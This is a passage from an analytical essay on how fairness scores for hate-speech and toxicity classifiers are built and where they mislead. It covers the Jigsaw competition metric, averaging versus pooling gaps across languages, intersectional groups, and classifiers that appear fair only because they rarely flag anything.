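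A score based on the maximum also depends on whether FPED and FNED are added before or after the maximum is taken. BERT's 0.231 comes from adding FPED and FNED for each attribute and then picking the largest sum. Picking the largest FPED (0.186, for ethnicity) and the largest FNED (0.090, for age) before adding them gives 0.276. The CNN scores 0.232 either way, so BERT is nearly tied with it under the first method but clearly worse under the second. The order doesn't affect the mean, because the mean of the sums equals the sum of the means.

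Published sums should be checked before they are averaged. For logistic regression on Spanish tweets, Huang and colleagues report a gender SUM-ED of 0.292, but its two parts, 0.131 and 0.061, add up to 0.192. This error would raise the average across four attributes by 0.025, which is more than the 0.015 difference between logistic regression and the CNN in English.

### The Jigsaw competition score

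Probably the best-known combined score for toxicity classifiers comes from a 2019 competition that Jigsaw ran on the Civil Comments data. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Jigsaw's slides for the conference series Data Council. The score uses the three AUCs of Borkan and colleagues: subgroup, BPSN and BNSP. A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives, and a low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives.

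Each AUC has nine values, one for each of nine groups that the comments mention. A power mean, M, reduces the nine values to one:

**M = [(a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ + … + a₉ᵖ) ÷ 9]^(1/p), with p = −5**

**score = ¼ × overall AUC + ¼ × M(subgroup AUCs) + ¼ × M(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ × M(BNSP AUCs)**

The exponent and weights match those in *grade.py*, a script that calculates the score for MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of past data-science competitions for testing AI agents.

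A power mean with p = 1 is the ordinary mean. As p falls, the result moves towards the smallest value, so classifiers that do well on their worst group score better under a negative exponent. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.50, the ordinary mean is 0.90 and the Jigsaw power mean is 0.73. For gaps, where high values are bad, the exponent must be above 1 to give the worst group more weight. The root mean square is the power mean with p = 2.

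In practice the AUCs are often close together, and the exponent then makes little difference. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained one BERT model on a mixture of comments and another on the same number of comments that mentioned identities rarely or not at all. They published all the AUCs but no combined score. The formula gives:

| Part of the score | Mixed training data | Identity-free training data |
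|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| Subgroup AUCs, power mean | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| BPSN AUCs, power mean | 0.899 | 0.941 |
| BNSP AUCs, power mean | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| **Jigsaw score** | **0.934** | **0.936** |

For the mixed model, the ordinary mean of the subgroup AUCs is 0.900, close to the power mean of 0.896. The exponent still has some effect, since a small improvement in the lowest subgroup AUC (0.861, for gay people) raises the score about 1.7 times as much as the same improvement in the highest (0.938, for Christians).

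Bikkanur and Zorian preferred the mixed model because it separated toxic from harmless comments better within nearly every group. The other model has a slightly better Jigsaw score because its advantage on harmless comments about the groups outweighs its two disadvantages. That ranking might suit a site concerned mostly with false positives, but probably not one concerned with missed abuse.

Unlike an average of bias across attributes, the Jigsaw score rewards accuracy as well as equality, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.80 for every group scores lower than one whose AUCs range from 0.85 to 0.95. It also combines groups directly, without first calculating a gap for each attribute. Of the nine groups, three are defined by religion (Christians, Jews and Muslims), two by gender, two by race, one by sexual orientation and one by mental illness, with none defined by age or country.

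Within each power mean, the formula treats the nine groups alike, however many comments mention them. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) reports 64,544 comments about men in the competition data and 7,669 about Jewish people. Equal treatment seems right for a fairness score, because otherwise the results for men would count far more than those for smaller groups. But the AUCs for small groups are also less precise, and the power mean gives extra influence to the lowest AUC, even if it is low by chance.

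Scores from MLE-bench need care because its script turns every prediction into 0 or 1, with a cut-off of 0.5, before it calculates the AUCs. An AUC calculated this way is only the average of the TPR and the share of harmless texts passed at that threshold. In the earlier example with 16 comments, the subgroup AUC for comments about gay people would fall from 0.88 to 0.63, although the classifier's scores are the same. The AUCs then depend on a threshold, which Borkan and colleagues designed them to avoid.

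### Averaging languages or pooling them

A multilingual classifier has a set of gaps for each language. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, used Huang and colleagues' corpus to compare ways of making a multilingual BERT model fairer. They proposed four measures and reported them separately for each attribute:

| Measure | How they calculated it |
|---|---|
| Monolingual equality difference | FPED in each language, averaged over the languages |
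| Multilingual equality difference | One FPED for the tweets of all languages together |
| Multilingual equality performance difference | Each language's distance from the average F-score, averaged over the languages |
| Strategy destructiveness | Average increase in the gaps of the attributes that a method wasn't meant to fix |

The formulas for the first and third measures sum over languages, but the published results are averages. For age, the five gaps of the BERT model trained on all languages together add up to 0.3225, and the table lists their average, 0.0645. None of the measures compares false negative rates, so a method could leave one group exposed to much more hate speech without affecting the first two measures.

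These are the results for the same BERT model:

| Attribute | Gap in English | Average of the languages' gaps | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0583 | 0.0645 | 0.0306 |
| Gender | 0.0583 | 0.0645 | 0.0126 |
| Ethnicity | 0.0562 | 0.0278 | 0.0540 |
| Country | 0.0431 | 0.0562 | 0.0059 |

Averaging the languages makes ethnicity look like the smallest problem, while pooling them makes it look like the largest. The mean gap across the four attributes is 0.053 when the languages are averaged and 0.026 when they are pooled.

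Part of the difference comes from how much each language counts. A pooled FPR counts every harmless tweet equally, and English supplies nearly three quarters of the corpus's harmless tweets, compared with about 2% for Portuguese. An average over five languages gives each a fifth of the weight. This difference in weighting explains the result for ethnicity, since weighting the three available language gaps by their numbers of harmless tweets gives about 0.053, close to the pooled 0.054.

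Weighting can't explain the results for the other attributes. For age, the same calculation gives about 0.051, still well above 0.0306. Pooling can shrink gaps in two other ways, and it can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single language. In the invented cases below, languages X and Y have the same number of harmless tweets.

| Case | FPR in X (younger, older) | FPR in Y (younger, older) | Share of each group's harmless tweets in X (younger, older) | Average gap | Pooled gap |
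|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 20%, 10% | 10%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 10 points | 0 |
| Different mix hides a gap | 10%, 20% | 30%, 40% | 25%, 75% | 10 points | 0 |
| Different mix creates a gap | 10%, 10% | 30%, 30% | 80%, 20% | 0 | 12 points |

In the second case, older users have a higher FPR in both languages. But they mostly write in X, where the classifier makes fewer false positives, while younger users mostly write in Y, so both groups have a pooled FPR of 25%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

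The age figures for BERT may be wrong, though. In Lin and colleagues' tables, this model's gaps for age and gender are identical to four decimal places in all five languages, which is almost certainly a copying error. In English, the repeated value is 0.0583, which fits the other models' gender gaps (0.050 to 0.079) better than their age gaps (0.089 to 0.113). If the repeated values are the gender gaps, the true average for age is probably higher than 0.0645.

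The choice between averaging and pooling can also reverse a ranking. Lin and colleagues tested three existing methods for making the model fairer or more robust: FGM and PGD, which train it on slightly distorted inputs, and Sent-Debias, which alters how it represents sentences. These are the means across the four attributes:

| Model | Mean with averaged languages | Mean with pooled languages |
|---|---|---|
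| BERT, unchanged | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| FGM | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| PGD | 0.089 | 0.029 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.030 | 0.054 |

Sent-Debias ranks first when its gaps are averaged across languages but last when the languages are pooled. Its age gap is 0.113 in English but only 0.006 to 0.020 in the other four languages, which get 80% of the weight in the average. Lin and colleagues suspect that it looks fair in those four languages because it performs poorly. Its pooled gaps for age and gender are suspiciously identical, but it would still rank last if one of them were zero.

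Averaging the gaps across languages seems the better default, because a gap in Portuguese matters to Portuguese-speaking users regardless of how many English tweets are in the corpus. A pooled gap depends on the corpus's mix of languages, which a real platform is unlikely to share. Pooling can still be useful when a platform uses its own posts, because the pooled gap includes the extra false positives a group may suffer when its members write in a language the classifier handles badly.

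### Differences between languages and harm to other attributes

The performance difference between languages treats language as the attribute. It uses the macro-averaged F-score, an accuracy measure that gives the hateful and harmless categories equal weight. For the BERT model trained on all languages together, the F-score is 85% in English and 55% in Portuguese, and the five languages' scores differ from their mean of 68% by an average of 8.1 points. Lin and colleagues don't give this measure for five BERT models trained on one language each, but those models' F-scores imply 6.5 points. An average across gender, age, country and ethnicity doesn't measure inequality between languages, because a classifier could treat all groups alike within each language and still be nearly useless in one of them.

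Strategy destructiveness shows whether fixing one attribute makes others worse. The printed formula is:

**destructiveness = average over the other attributes of min(new gap − old gap, 0)**

This can't be right, because "min" turns every increase into zero and keeps the decreases, so the result could never be positive. Yet nearly all the published values are. The results for FGM show what Lin and colleagues actually calculated:

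| Attribute | Gap before | Gap with FGM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0645 | 0.0562 | −0.0083 |
| Gender | 0.0645 | 0.0685 | +0.0040 |
| Ethnicity | 0.0278 | 0.0886 | +0.0608 |
| Country | 0.0562 | 0.1065 | +0.0503 |

When age is the attribute to fix, the three other changes average 0.038, which agrees with the published 0.0383. Using "min" would give zero. Replacing "min" with "max" also reproduces the published values for the other three attributes, apart from rounding.

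Even with that correction, the measure ignores improvements. A method that widened one of the other gaps by 0.03 and narrowed the other two by 0.10 each would have a destructiveness of 0.01, although it helped on balance. The average across-attribute bias includes changes in both directions, but it doesn't show which attribute's gap widened when another's narrowed, so the two measures are best read together.

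Lin and colleagues' own method trains the model to represent tweets with the same label similarly, whichever group the writer belongs to. Applied to age, it lowered the average age gap by 0.011, from 0.0645 to 0.0536. Its destructiveness was 0.0235, so the other attributes' gaps grew on average by more than the age gap shrank, leaving out any that also shrank. The possible copying error makes these figures uncertain, but they suggest that a researcher who looked only at age would have missed most of the effect.

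An average across-attribute bias describes a classifier only if all the gaps come from that classifier. This method produced four different models, one to fix each attribute, and no site could use all four at once. Averaging the method's four main results would give 0.039, lower than the unchanged model's 0.053, but that average would not describe any one of the four models.

### Missing attributes

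Huang and colleagues omit country and ethnicity for Italian and Polish because the groups are so unequal in size. The Italian test set, for example, would contain very few tweets by non-white users. Leaving these gaps out is sensible, but an average for Italian or Polish then covers only age and gender.

This can exaggerate differences between languages. For the RNN, the mean SUM-ED is 0.195 in Italian, about twice the English mean of 0.096. But the English mean includes country and ethnicity, which have smaller gaps than age. On age and gender alone, the English mean is 0.114, so the Italian mean is only 1.7 times as high. Adding up the gaps instead of averaging them understates the difference. The sums are almost equal, at 0.390 for Italian and 0.383 for English, because Italian has only two gaps to add and English has four.

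Missing results also make the order of averaging matter. Lin and colleagues have age and gender gaps for five languages but country and ethnicity gaps for only three, or 16 gaps in total. For the unchanged BERT model, there are three reasonable ways to average them:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the languages for each attribute, then the attributes | 0.053 |
| Average the attributes for each language, then the languages | 0.051 |
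| Average all 16 gaps at once | 0.056 |

With a complete set of 20 gaps, all three methods would give the same answer. The differences here are small, but they could decide a close ranking. Filling the empty cells with zeros would be worse, because it would treat an unmeasured gap as perfect fairness. A researcher comparing languages should use only the attributes available for all of them. Using only English, Portuguese and Spanish is safer when comparing classifiers on all four attributes.

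## What can an average across attributes hide?

An average across attributes can rank a classifier with one very large gap ahead of a classifier with four moderate ones. Here are the FPR gaps of two invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Gender | Age | Country | Ethnicity | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

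B has the lower mean, although it might flag 5% of white users' harmless posts and 30% of non-white users'.

The maximum is better for deciding whether a classifier is acceptable at all, because small gaps for gender, age and country don't compensate a non-white user whose harmless posts keep being removed. In *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) defend worst-case measures with the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off. The mean is better for tracking progress. If a developer eliminated A's gender, age and country gaps, the mean would fall from 0.08 to 0.02, but the maximum would stay at 0.08. A chance error in the largest gap also moves the mean only a quarter as much as it moves the maximum.

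The two rules also give different results on real data. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on Huang and colleagues' English tweets while limiting how far any group's TPR could differ from the overall TPR. They tried this with three sets of groups, then measured the distance from the overall TPR for all 80 groups defined by one or more of the four attributes.

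| Groups limited in training | F-score | Mean distance | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| The 8 single-attribute groups, such as women | 0.724 | 0.031 | 0.274 |
| The 16 combinations of all four attributes | 0.746 | 0.043 | 0.172 |
| All 80 groups | 0.715 | 0.047 | 0.150 |

The mean and the maximum rank the three modified networks in opposite orders. The network with the best mean still has a group whose TPR is 27 points from the overall rate. With a stricter limit on lost accuracy, the two rankings aren't exact opposites, but the network with the best mean again doesn't have the best maximum.

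### Which group, and which error

An average of SUM-EDs doesn't show which group is worse off, or whether the classifier silences its members or fails to protect them. These three invented classifiers all have a SUM-ED of 0.20:

| Classifier | FPR, posts about women | FPR, posts about men | FNR, posts about women | FNR, posts about men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter on posts about women | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
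| Stricter on posts about men | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Less accurate on posts about women | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The first classifier removes more harmless posts about women but also catches more of the abuse aimed at them. The third does worse at both. A different threshold for posts about women might fix the first, while the third needs better training.

Some formulas do even worse than SUM-ED here. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a worst-case measure that adds each group's FPR to its TPR and takes half the difference between the highest and lowest sums. For the third classifier, the sums are 20 + 80 for women and 10 + 90 for men. Women's higher FPR and lower TPR cancel out, so the classifier gets a perfect score of zero even though it is worse for women on both rates.

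Gaps in false positives and gaps in missed hate speech can also have different causes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests language models as hate-speech classifiers. One model, GLM, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. When the comparison used the same sentence with different groups, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Gaps in missed hate speech mostly remained under this control. Adding the two gaps would therefore mix a feature of the test set with a fault in the classifier.

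The simplest remedy is to publish the direction of each gap. Stranisci and colleagues divide each gender's flag rate by the rate for men, so a ratio above 1 means the system flags that gender more often than men. Averaging signed gaps across attributes would be a mistake, though, because gaps in opposite directions would cancel out.

Readers can't safely guess which groups a classifier does worse on. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 had an F-score of 84.2% on texts about gender groups overall, but 73.8% on texts about men.

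### Groups that no single attribute reveals

Even a signed gap for every attribute can miss a badly treated group. Suppose younger men, older men, younger women and older women each wrote 100 harmless posts, and a classifier has these FPRs:

| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 30% | **20%** |
| Women | 30% | 10% | **20%** |
| Both genders | **20%** | **20%** | **20%** |

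The gender gap and the age gap are both zero, so any average or maximum of the two is also zero. But the classifier is three times as likely to flag a harmless post by a younger woman as one by a younger man. The largest gap between intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes, is 20 points. Researchers call it fairness gerrymandering when a classifier appears fair on each attribute separately but treats combinations of them unequally.

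Perfect cancellation like this must be rare, because it needs matching numbers and effects. Partial masking is more plausible. Ghosh and colleagues examined a program that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. Women seemed better off than men, with an FNR of 0.6% compared with 1.7%, but the rate was 3.9% for Black women and 1.5% for white men.

Hate-speech labels show similar reversals. According to *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022), annotators labelled masculine speech as offensive or hateful more often than feminine speech overall. But among the standard American English tweets in one dataset, they labelled 48% of the feminine tweets offensive and 16% of the masculine ones. These are differences in labels, not in classifier errors, but a classifier trained on such labels could easily learn the pattern.

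### What single-attribute gaps imply about combinations

The largest intersectional gap must be at least as large as the largest single-attribute gap. The FPR for women is a weighted average of the FPRs for younger and older women, so it lies between them, and the same holds for every other group. Classifier B must therefore have an intersectional gap of at least 0.25. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) prove the equivalent result for ratios in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*.

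Without further assumptions, we can't estimate the largest intersectional gap from the single-attribute gaps, as the example with two zero gaps shows. The simplest assumptions are that each attribute adds a fixed amount to a user's chance of a false positive and that the attributes are unrelated among harmless posts. The largest intersectional gap is then the sum of the four single-attribute gaps, which is 0.32 for A and 0.28 for B. A's FPR might range from 2% for the best-treated combination to 34% for the worst, and B's from 2% to 30%.

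Under this assumption, the mean is exactly a quarter of the largest gap between any two combinations, so it ranks the two classifiers correctly by their worst intersectional gap, while the maximum across attributes ranks them in the wrong order. This seems to me the best argument for the mean.

 

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, worked out when such sums are exact. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' chances of getting the same decision. Intersectional unfairness is then at most the sum of the single-attribute values, on two conditions:

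- The attributes are independent of each other among all the posts.
- They are also independent among the posts that got the same decision.

The example with younger and older men and women meets the first condition but not the second. Of the 80 flagged posts, 60 come from younger women or older men, so among flagged posts an author's gender is a good clue to their age.

Molina and Loiseau concede that real data almost never meet both conditions. For a yes-or-no classifier, both can hold exactly only if at most one attribute has a gap. If women and older users were both overrepresented among flagged posts and underrepresented among the rest, gender and age would be correlated across all posts combined, which the first condition rules out.

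They also prove a bound that needs neither condition. It covers a chosen share of comparisons between people, such as 90%, and adds a penalty for dependence between the attributes:

**bound = sum of single-attribute values + 2√2 × s ÷ √δ**

Here δ is the share of comparisons left out, and s is zero when both conditions hold. With δ = 0.1, the penalty is about 8.9 × s, so if s is 0.1, the ratio between two groups can be up to 2.4 times as large as the sum alone implies. The 10% of comparisons left out may also include the worst-treated group. Molina and Loiseau call their bounds "not very effective", but in their tests on US census data with eight attributes, the plain sum came reasonably close to the true value, so it is a sensible first guess, though it isn't guaranteed to be close.

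An intersectional gap can exceed every single-attribute gap simply because the effects of the attributes add up, so its size doesn't prove that a classifier treats the combination in a special way. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) used 150 artificial datasets in which the effects only added up. A common test for intersectional bias still flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations, while the paper's own test, which looks for departures from the sum, flagged 0.09. When 13 open language models answered questionnaires about 10,000 fictional Indian people, the paper found such departures in 3.0% of combinations. That experiment didn't involve toxicity, and users whose posts are removed are affected whether or not the cause is addition. But if addition explains most intersectional gaps in toxicity classifiers too, four signed single-attribute gaps would usually be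 enough to identify the worst-treated combination.

### Measuring the combinations directly

The safer course is to calculate an error rate for every combination and then summarise the rates. Ghosh and colleagues propose the min-max ratio:

**min-max ratio = lowest rate of any intersectional group ÷ highest rate of any intersectional group**

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For the bar-exam program, the lowest FNR was 0.24%, for Asian women, and the highest was 6.5%, for Black men. The ratio is therefore 0.037, which looks very unequal. The ratio of the same program's TPRs is 0.94, which looks nearly equal. The ratio is easy to explain, but readers need the underlying rates to interpret it.

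Wastvedt and colleagues use differences, and summarise them by their mean, maximum and variance over all pairs of intersectional groups. Each of the three reveals something that the others miss:

| FPRs of the intersectional groups | Mean gap | Maximum gap | Variance of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| 10%, 22%, 34%, 46% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Fifteen groups at 10%, one at 50% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.018 |

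The first two rows have the same mean, but their variances distinguish one badly treated group from a steady spread. The third row shows a weakness that Wastvedt and colleagues point out. As the number of groups grows, the mean becomes less sensitive to one group's bad treatment, while the maximum stays the same.

An average of single-attribute gaps is even less sensitive when the badly treated group is small. Suppose the four groups in the first row come from two independent attributes, each with a minority that wrote 20% of the harmless posts. If the group at 50% belongs to both minorities, it wrote only 4% of those posts. Each minority as a whole has an FPR of 18%, compared with 10% for everyone else, so both single-attribute gaps are 0.08, while the largest intersectional gap is 0.40.

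Every measure of inequality has a further limitation, which is that it ignores how well the worst-treated group fares in absolute terms. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, trained one classifier on Huang and colleagues' English tweets and another with extra artificial examples for small groups:

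| Training data | Lowest group FPR | Highest group FPR | Difference | Min-max ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 18% | 46% | 28 points | 0.39 |
| With artificial examples | 6% | 36% | 30 points | 0.17 |

The second classifier is less equal by both measures, but its worst-treated group has fewer false positives and its balanced accuracy is the same. In the opposite case, called levelling down, a developer narrows a gap by making results worse for the best-treated group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell reject this as a form of fairness because it doesn't benefit anyone.

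*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, proposes a score that combines inequality with the worst group's error rate. For FPRs, the equally weighted version is half the highest FPR plus half the min-max ratio, and a lower score is supposed to mean a fairer classifier. But the min-max ratio is highest when all groups have the same FPR, so inequality lowers this part of the score and makes the classifier look fairer. A classifier with an FPR of 30% for every group would score 0.65, while the one in the table, whose FPRs range from 6% to 36%, scored 0.27. Reporting the highest FPR next to the gap avoids this problem.

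### What intersectional tests of hate-speech classifiers have found

On Huang and colleagues' English tweets, the 2023 paper found that an ordinary neural network had an FPR of 18% for the best-treated combination of attributes and 47% for the worst, a gap of 29 points. The largest single-attribute FPR gap that Huang and colleagues reported for English was 12 points, though the comparison is rough because the two studies tested different classifiers. For each of Huang and colleagues' three older classifiers, the four single-attribute FPR gaps add up to 23 to 30 points, so the sum of the separate gaps could by itself account for a range of this size.

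Chance probably contributes too, because intersectional groups are small. The English data in the 2024 paper include 14,171 tweets by men, but only 3,277 by African American men under 45. The test set has 5,032 tweets, or about 315 for each of the 16 combinations if they were equally common. In Polish, only 86 accounts would be split among 16 combinations. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) names sparse data as a weakness of comparing the groups with the highest and lowest rates, since this comparison requires a rate for every group.

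The 2023 paper also reports that the worst group's results deteriorate as researchers add attributes, and gives the shrinking number of training examples as the reason. Part of the deterioration is arithmetic, because when a group is split in two, at least one part must have an error rate as high as the whole group's, so splitting can never lower the worst rate.

Recent work on toxicity still mostly reports one attribute at a time. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) usefully reports the result for every gender and racial group in a hate-speech dataset, along with the average and the worst group. Suvarna and colleagues leave combinations of attributes to future work. Khorramrouz and Levy tested 24 combinations, such as Mexican men, in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies how often chatbots refuse requests about different groups. However,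 they built the combinations from the groups with the highest and lowest refusal rates, so they could have missed an unusual rate for a combination of two groups that each looked average.

A combined rate can hide large differences between groups, even without intersections. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 41% of non-hateful posts about eight groups as hate speech. The rate was 82% for posts about Jewish people and 14% for posts about women. One of the eight groups had only four posts.

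### Correlated attributes

When attributes are correlated, an average can count one cause more than once. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of white users' harmless posts and 30% of non-white users', whichever country they live in. Each group wrote half of the harmless posts, but 70% of the non-white users' posts and 30% of the white users' come from outside the main country. The FPR is then 24% outside the main country and 16% inside it. The classifier doesn't use country, but the correlation adds a country gap of 0.08 to the ethnicity gap of 0.20. If the gender and age gaps are zero, the mean of the four gaps is 0.07, whereas it would be 0.05 if ethnicity and country were uncorrelated.

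The country gap belongs in a description of who is affected, because users outside the main country do lose more harmless posts. But it is misleading in a diagnosis of the classifier, because fixing the response to ethnicity would remove both the ethnicity gap and the country gap. Researchers can separate the effects of country and ethnicity by comparing countries within each ethnic group, or with a regression that includes all the attributes, as Rahul and colleagues do. They also chose most of their fictional people's attributes independently of one another, because real samples often contain too few people with unusual combinations.

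### Why equal weights are a value judgement

An unweighted mean counts a one-point gender gap and a one-point ethnicity gap equally, however many people each affects. If researchers weighted gaps by the number of people in the disadvantaged group, a gap affecting the non-white 2% of Huang and colleagues' Italian-language users would almost disappear from the score. Molina and Loiseau criticise weighting by size because it permits very unfair treatment of tiny groups. But they also say that a system that discriminates against one person in a thousand is arguably fair to an extent, and that its operator might be able to compensate that person directly.

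The average depends on which attributes are tested as much as on how they are weighted. If a researcher added religion to the test and B had no religion gap, B's mean would fall from 0.07 to 0.056 without any change to the classifier.

Researchers have to choose weights, but they can show how much the result depends on them. B has a lower weighted mean than A as long as ethnicity gets less than about 29% of the weight, however the rest is divided among gender, age and country. Equal weights give ethnicity 25%, so a reader who considers it only slightly more important than the other attributes would prefer A.

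## Can a classifier look fair because it is inaccurate?

A program that never flags anything has the best possible average across-attribute bias, whatever weights the researcher chose. In every group, it misses 100% of the hateful texts and wrongly flags 0% of the harmless ones, so all its gaps are zero. A program that flags everything also has no gaps, and one that flags texts at random has none on average. The table compares such programs with the classifier from the first section's invented example, in which 20% of group A's texts and 40% of group B's are hateful.

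| Program | FPR (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | SUM-ED | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 80%, 60% |
| Flags everything | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 20%, 40% |
| Tosses a coin | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 50%, 50% |
| Classifier from the first section | 10%, 20% | 60%, 90% | 40 points | 28 points | 84%, 84% |

The accuracy gap between groups is a slightly better check. It is 20 points for the programs that always give the same answer, because the groups have different base rates, but it is zero for the coin toss.

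A working classifier can get a lower score in the same way. Suppose the classifier in the last row labels every second text as not hateful, regardless of content. Its FPR and TPR halve for both groups, so all the gaps in the table halve too, and SUM-ED falls from 40 points to 20, but the number of missed hateful texts triples from 120 to 360. In general, automatically labelling a random share s of the texts as not hateful multiplies every FPR, TPR and demographic parity gap by 1 − s.

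### BERT on English tweets

BERT had the smallest gaps in Huang and colleagues' English results, but its AUC was only 0.581, not far from chance. The RNN's AUC was 0.938.

BERT's error rates are not in the published results, but its accuracy of 70.5% and macro-averaged F-score of 57.9% largely determine them. These two figures imply that BERT correctly flagged about 8% of all the tweets as hateful. Since 37% of the English tweets are hateful, it missed nearly four out of five of them, and its tiny FNEDs mean that it missed a similar share in every group. Its FPR must have been roughly 1%, so the FPR gap between groups could hardly be large. The reported age gap of 1.2 points is about as big as the rate itself.

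Huang and colleagues suggest that BERT did badly because it had learned from Wikipedia articles, which are unlike tweets. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues later trained a multilingual BERT on the same corpus's English tweets and got an AUC of 0.932. Its FPED was 0.098 for age and 0.050 for gender, compared with 0.012 and 0.009 for the earlier BERT. The later model's scores are about as large as those of the other working classifiers. The two studies differ in other ways, but the first BERT most likely looked fair because it hardly detected hate speech at all.

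### "False fairness" in four languages

Lin and colleagues suspected the same of Sent-Debias, the method with the lowest average age gap in their tests. Its AUCs support them:

| Language | AUC | Age gap (FPED) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.898 | 0.113 |
| Italian | 0.497 | 0.020 |
| Spanish | 0.487 | 0.006 |
| Polish | 0.351 | 0.020 |
| Portuguese | 0.386 | 0.020 |
| Average | 0.524 | 0.036 |

The classifier works only in English, where its age gap is the largest of any method. In the other four languages it does no better than chance. Lin and colleagues call this "false fairness" and say that the model puts most texts into whichever category is easier. That explanation fits the Spanish results well, but not the 58% accuracy reported for Polish. Labelling every Polish text "harmless" would be right at least 85% of the time, so something else must have gone wrong there.

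### Language models that always give the same answer

In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the best of many classifiers while they are already in use. One of their tests uses 56 language models' judgments of whether each of 2,000 comments from Civil Comments was toxic. Half the comments mention Black people and half mention white people, and 29.4% of them are toxic.

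| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 29.5% | 0.2 points |
| GLM and three others | 70.6% | 0.0 points |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 71.2% | 2.0 points |
| RedPajama-INCITE-Instruct-3B | 72.2% | 9.1 points |
| RedPajama-INCITE-Base-3B | 53.8% | 76.1 points |

Always answering "toxic" would be right 29.4% of the time, so OPT-66B must have given that answer almost every time. GLM and the three other models with the same result must have always answered "not toxic", which is right 70.6% of the time. Only six of the 56 models were more accurate than that. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the fairness measure than about today's language models.

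An inaccurate classifier can still treat groups unequally. The model in the last row was right only slightly more than half the time, yet it labelled comments about one group toxic far more often than comments about the other. Low accuracy is still a reason to distrust a small gap between groups.

Adding accuracy to the score doesn't automatically fix the problem. Kher and colleagues rank models by this formula, leaving out the cost of running them:

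**utility = accuracy − λ × gap**

The weight λ (lambda) is how much accuracy the user would give up to narrow the gap by one point. With λ = 0, the best model is the one with 72.2% accuracy. Once λ exceeds about 0.3, the four models that never flag anything score best. A user who cares that much about parity would therefore choose a model that does no moderation, and a more efficient search would find the same model faster.

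### Levelling down

These programs are extreme cases of levelling down. If a classifier catches 60% of the hate speech against one group and 90% of that against another, a developer can reduce the TPR gap to zero either by raising the 60% to 90% or by levelling down the 90% to 60%.

Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, present a software toolkit that narrows gaps by giving each group its own threshold. They tested it on the corpus of Huang and colleagues, using the gap in TPR between women and men:

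| Language | TPR gap before | TPR gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 points | 3.2 points | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Polish | 21.4 points | 10.1 points | 89.6% | 85.8% |
| Spanish | 9.4 points | 1.6 points | 69.8% | 67.3% |
| Portuguese | 17.3 points | 1.3 points | 60.7% | 52.1% |
| Italian | 7.8 points | 0.4 points | 75.6% | 77.5% |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that fairness improved with minimal sacrifice, but this is too generous for Portuguese. That test set has 163 tweets, of which 84 are harmless, so passing all of them would be right 51.5% of the time. One gender wrote 24 of the hateful tweets and the other wrote 55. With these counts, only two results fit both the published accuracy of 52.1% and the published gap of 1.29 points:

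- The classifier caught 1 of the 24 and 3 of the 55, and wrongly flagged 3 harmless tweets.
- It caught 23 of the 24 and 52 of the 55, and wrongly flagged 74 of the 84 harmless tweets.

Either way, the classifier gave nearly every tweet the same label. Before the change, it had caught between 26 and 53 of the 79 hateful tweets. If the first result is correct, the toolkit made the classifier fairer by making it miss almost all hate speech.

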